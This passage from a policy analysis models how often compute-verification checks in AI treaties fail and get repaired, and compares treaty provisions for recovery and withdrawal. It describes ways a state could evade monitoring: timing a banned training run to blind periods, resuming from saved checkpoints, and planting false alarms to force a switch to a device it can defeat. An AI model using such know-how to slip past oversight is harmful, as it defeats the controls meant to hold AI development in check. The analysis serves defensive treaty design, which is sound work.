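A break can go unnoticed for so long that these differences in recovery speed no longer matter. In the example, researchers took 210 days to find the mistake, so the six-month deadline had passed before anyone could begin a repair. A treaty can set a deadline only from the day someone reports a flaw. Finding flaws sooner requires looking for them continuously, and the test facilities and prize competitions that IFP recommends could help.

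### When breaks keep happening

Even a quick repair may not be enough if the check soon breaks again. Suppose a check works for *S* months, fails unnoticed for *U* months and is under repair for *R* months, and that this cycle repeats. Then:

share of time blind = (*U* + *R*) / (*S* + *U* + *R*)

If a verification system repeatedly works for 18 months and then has a break that takes 3 months to notice and 3 more to repair, the verifier lacks a working system for 6 of every 24 months, or 25% of the time.

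| Case | Sound months | Unnoticed months | Months under repair | Share of time blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Faster discovery | 18 | 1 | 3 | 18% |
| Faster repair | 18 | 3 | 1 | 18% |
| Faster discovery and repair | 18 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| More frequent breaks | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| More frequent breaks, with faster discovery and repair | 6 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Repair requires new AI chips | 18 | 3 | 13 | 47% |

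AI tools could move a verifier from the first row to the second-last. Researchers would find and fix each flaw three times as fast, but new flaws would also appear three times as often, so the verifier would be blind for the same share of the time. Each gap would be shorter, which would still help the verifier if a prohibited run needed several months without interruption.

Recovering from a break may not undo the training done during it, because an operator can save a checkpoint, stop training and resume months later. In the starting case, a prover that used its whole fleet for all six blind months could finish the 145-day run during the first break. If the parties restricted the chips as soon as they learned of the flaw, the prover would have only the three unnoticed months, or about 91 days. It could complete the remaining 54 days early in the next break, 21 months later than without the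 restrictions. A verifier should therefore add up the unnoticed time from all the breaks in a system.

A second check helps if it fails independently of the first. If each check is broken 25% of the time, both will be broken at once about 6% of the time, or six weeks every two years. But this assumes that breaks overlap only by chance. A prover that had secretly found a way to defeat one check could wait until the other was under repair. The verifier could make this harder by saving some unannounced inspections for such periods.

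### What the parties could agree beforehand

Several provisions would make the faster recovery paths available when a break occurs. Each could also disrupt honest work after a false alarm or give one party a new way to harm another.

Credentials that expire require the least judgement, because nobody has to prove a break before an old key stops working. The main false alarm would come from a breakdown at the renewal service, which would leave compliant chips without valid keys. If keys lasted 30 days, a five-day grace period would cover most breakdowns but would let a stolen key work for up to 35 days. A second issuer would help with longer breakdowns, and putting it in a different country would also prevent the first issuer from cutting off a rival.

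Spare verification devices cost more. At $1,500 per chip, a full set for 100,000 chips would cost $150 million, compared with $3 billion for the chips themselves. A false alarm would waste about two months of installation work, but the old devices could become the new spares once tests had shown they were sound. Abuse is a greater concern, because a party that had found a flaw in the stored design could raise a false alarm about the installed one to make everyone switch to the device it could defeat. To reduce this risk, the parties could store two alternative designs and choose between them at random on the day of the switch.

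A technical body that can amend an agreement's annexes would save the months governments take to meet and vote. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the body's director-general could immediately change the limits on training, the size of clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The changes would expire after 30 days unless a council of the United States and China approved them.

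This emergency power is quick enough for a one-month gap, but it does not cover the methods for verifying what chips are doing, which the body would change through its ordinary procedure. The emergency limits also last only thirty days, and almost any repair would take longer. A state that benefited from the break could wait for the limits to end and then refuse to renew them. It would be better for the limits to last until the repaired check covered nearly all the chips, unless several parties voted to end them sooner. To protect against false alarms, the director-general should have to show the evidence to experts from both sides within a few days. The power should allow only tighter limits, so that nobody could use a supposed emergency to permit a larger run.

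Repair deadlines need consequences that the parties have already accepted. Daley recommends a rapid process for challenges and graduated responses, such as more inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. A schedule based on the three gaps might work as follows:

- Within two days of a report, the verifier stops relying on the affected evidence.
- Within 10 days, experts from both sides try to reproduce the flaw on a test machine.
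- If they succeed, operators divide the affected chips into small clusters by day 30.
- Operators switch off any chips that are still unrepaired on day 180.

The recovery period would start when one party notifies the others. The United States and China could send this notice through their planned channel for AI incidents, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), although neither has proposed using the channel this way.

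Under this schedule, a false alarm would cost little, because operators would restrict nothing until the experts had reproduced the flaw. If operators instead had to stop 100,000 chips during the 10-day test, and each chip normally earned $2 an hour, the loss would be $48 million. A rival might repeatedly raise false alarms to cause such losses. The parties could limit how many alarms each may raise in a year, but they should count only alarms about flaws that the experts could not reproduce. Otherwise, a party might use up its allowance on real flaws and be unable to report the next one.

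Deadlines also give a chipmaker's government a way to hurt foreign customers, since it could delay a patch until their chips had to shut down. The restrictions should still apply to any unrepaired chip, because it is equally dangerous whoever caused the delay. But the agreement should penalize a state only if that state, or a company under its control, was responsible for the delay.

Rehearsals would show whether these deadlines were realistic. Daley proposes joint tests in short cycles that the parties can revise, beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested ways to monitor a nuclear test ban before governments had agreed to one, but notes that its work took two decades. IFP wants the US government to help build shared hardware test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre, and to use its dialogue with China to prepare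 verification measures. A useful drill would start with a planted flaw, end when the repair had been verified on every test machine, and record how long each stage took.

Drills can also reveal secrets. Daley warns that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a full-scale recovery drill would produce such a pattern. The parties could limit this by testing a small random sample of chips and reporting only whether they met the deadline. Political opponents might still present one failed drill as proof that the agreement was worthless. To guard against this, Daley proposes that the parties agree on the assumed attacker beforehand, disclose who paid for the test, have another team repeat it, and publish the conclusions and their uncertainty but not the method.

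### What the proposed treaties provide

Recent proposals for AI agreements focus more on monitoring than on repair. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, only four of which include verification methods both on the chips and outside them. The other four would have fewer technical alternatives if one kind of method failed. Scher et al. and Finke give the most detail on how an agreement would change or end.

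| Term | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Amendment | By consensus of a council that initially consists of the United States and China | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties must agree to them |
| If verification fails | Operators switch off the affected hardware, and inspectors check that it stays off | Not specified |
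| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, after extraordinary events | 4 months' notice, after extraordinary events |

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect when the council agrees, so the United States and China could repair a weak rule without waiting for other states to ratify the change. Inspectors must get access for a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year in each country. These procedures are much faster than any legal path in the comparison table.

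They are weakest when the suspected violator sits on the council. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a finding that its own chips must shut down. Challenge inspections also need consensus, so either member could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also run independent verification, including intelligence gathering. As a last resort, the draft permits other parties to take protective action ranging from sabotage to military strikes. That leaves a dangerous gap between a blocked inspection and the use of force. The council could narrow it by excluding a member from votes about its own compliance, although neither government would accept that easily.

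The notice periods for withdrawal also affect whether a party would wait for a repair. Finke bases the four-month period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large AI data centre, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is much shorter than the two years required by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but slightly longer than the three months required by New START. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing the most advanced AI.

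A four-month notice period is shorter than the fastest patch in the comparison table, so a government that lost confidence in a check could leave before engineers had repaired it. If the check stayed broken throughout that period, a member with 100,000 H100s could complete about 84% of a training run the size of Grok 4's before formally leaving. A twelve-month period would allow time for most patches but not for new chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires a departing state to give up or disable its large AI clusters under supervision, which would make withdrawal much less attractive if it could be enforced.

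Both proposals let a state leave after "extraordinary events", and a government could easily call a verification break one. A state might also be able to withdraw under the general law of treaties by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. That argument would be harder to make if the treaty had detailed terms for repairing breaks. The treaty could also state that a break does not justify withdrawal until a repair deadline has passed.

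Neither proposal includes a temporary measure for a party that no longer trusts a check but would prefer to stay in the agreement. The parties could agree that either may require both to switch off the same share of their computing capacity until the check is repaired. Inspectors could verify the shutdown by monitoring the power supply, without relying on the broken check. The party making the demand would lose computing power too, so it would have less reason to raise a false alarm. The arrangement would be fairest between countries with similar capacity, since with an equal percentage the larger country would switch off more chips, but the smaller one might have too few left for essential services.
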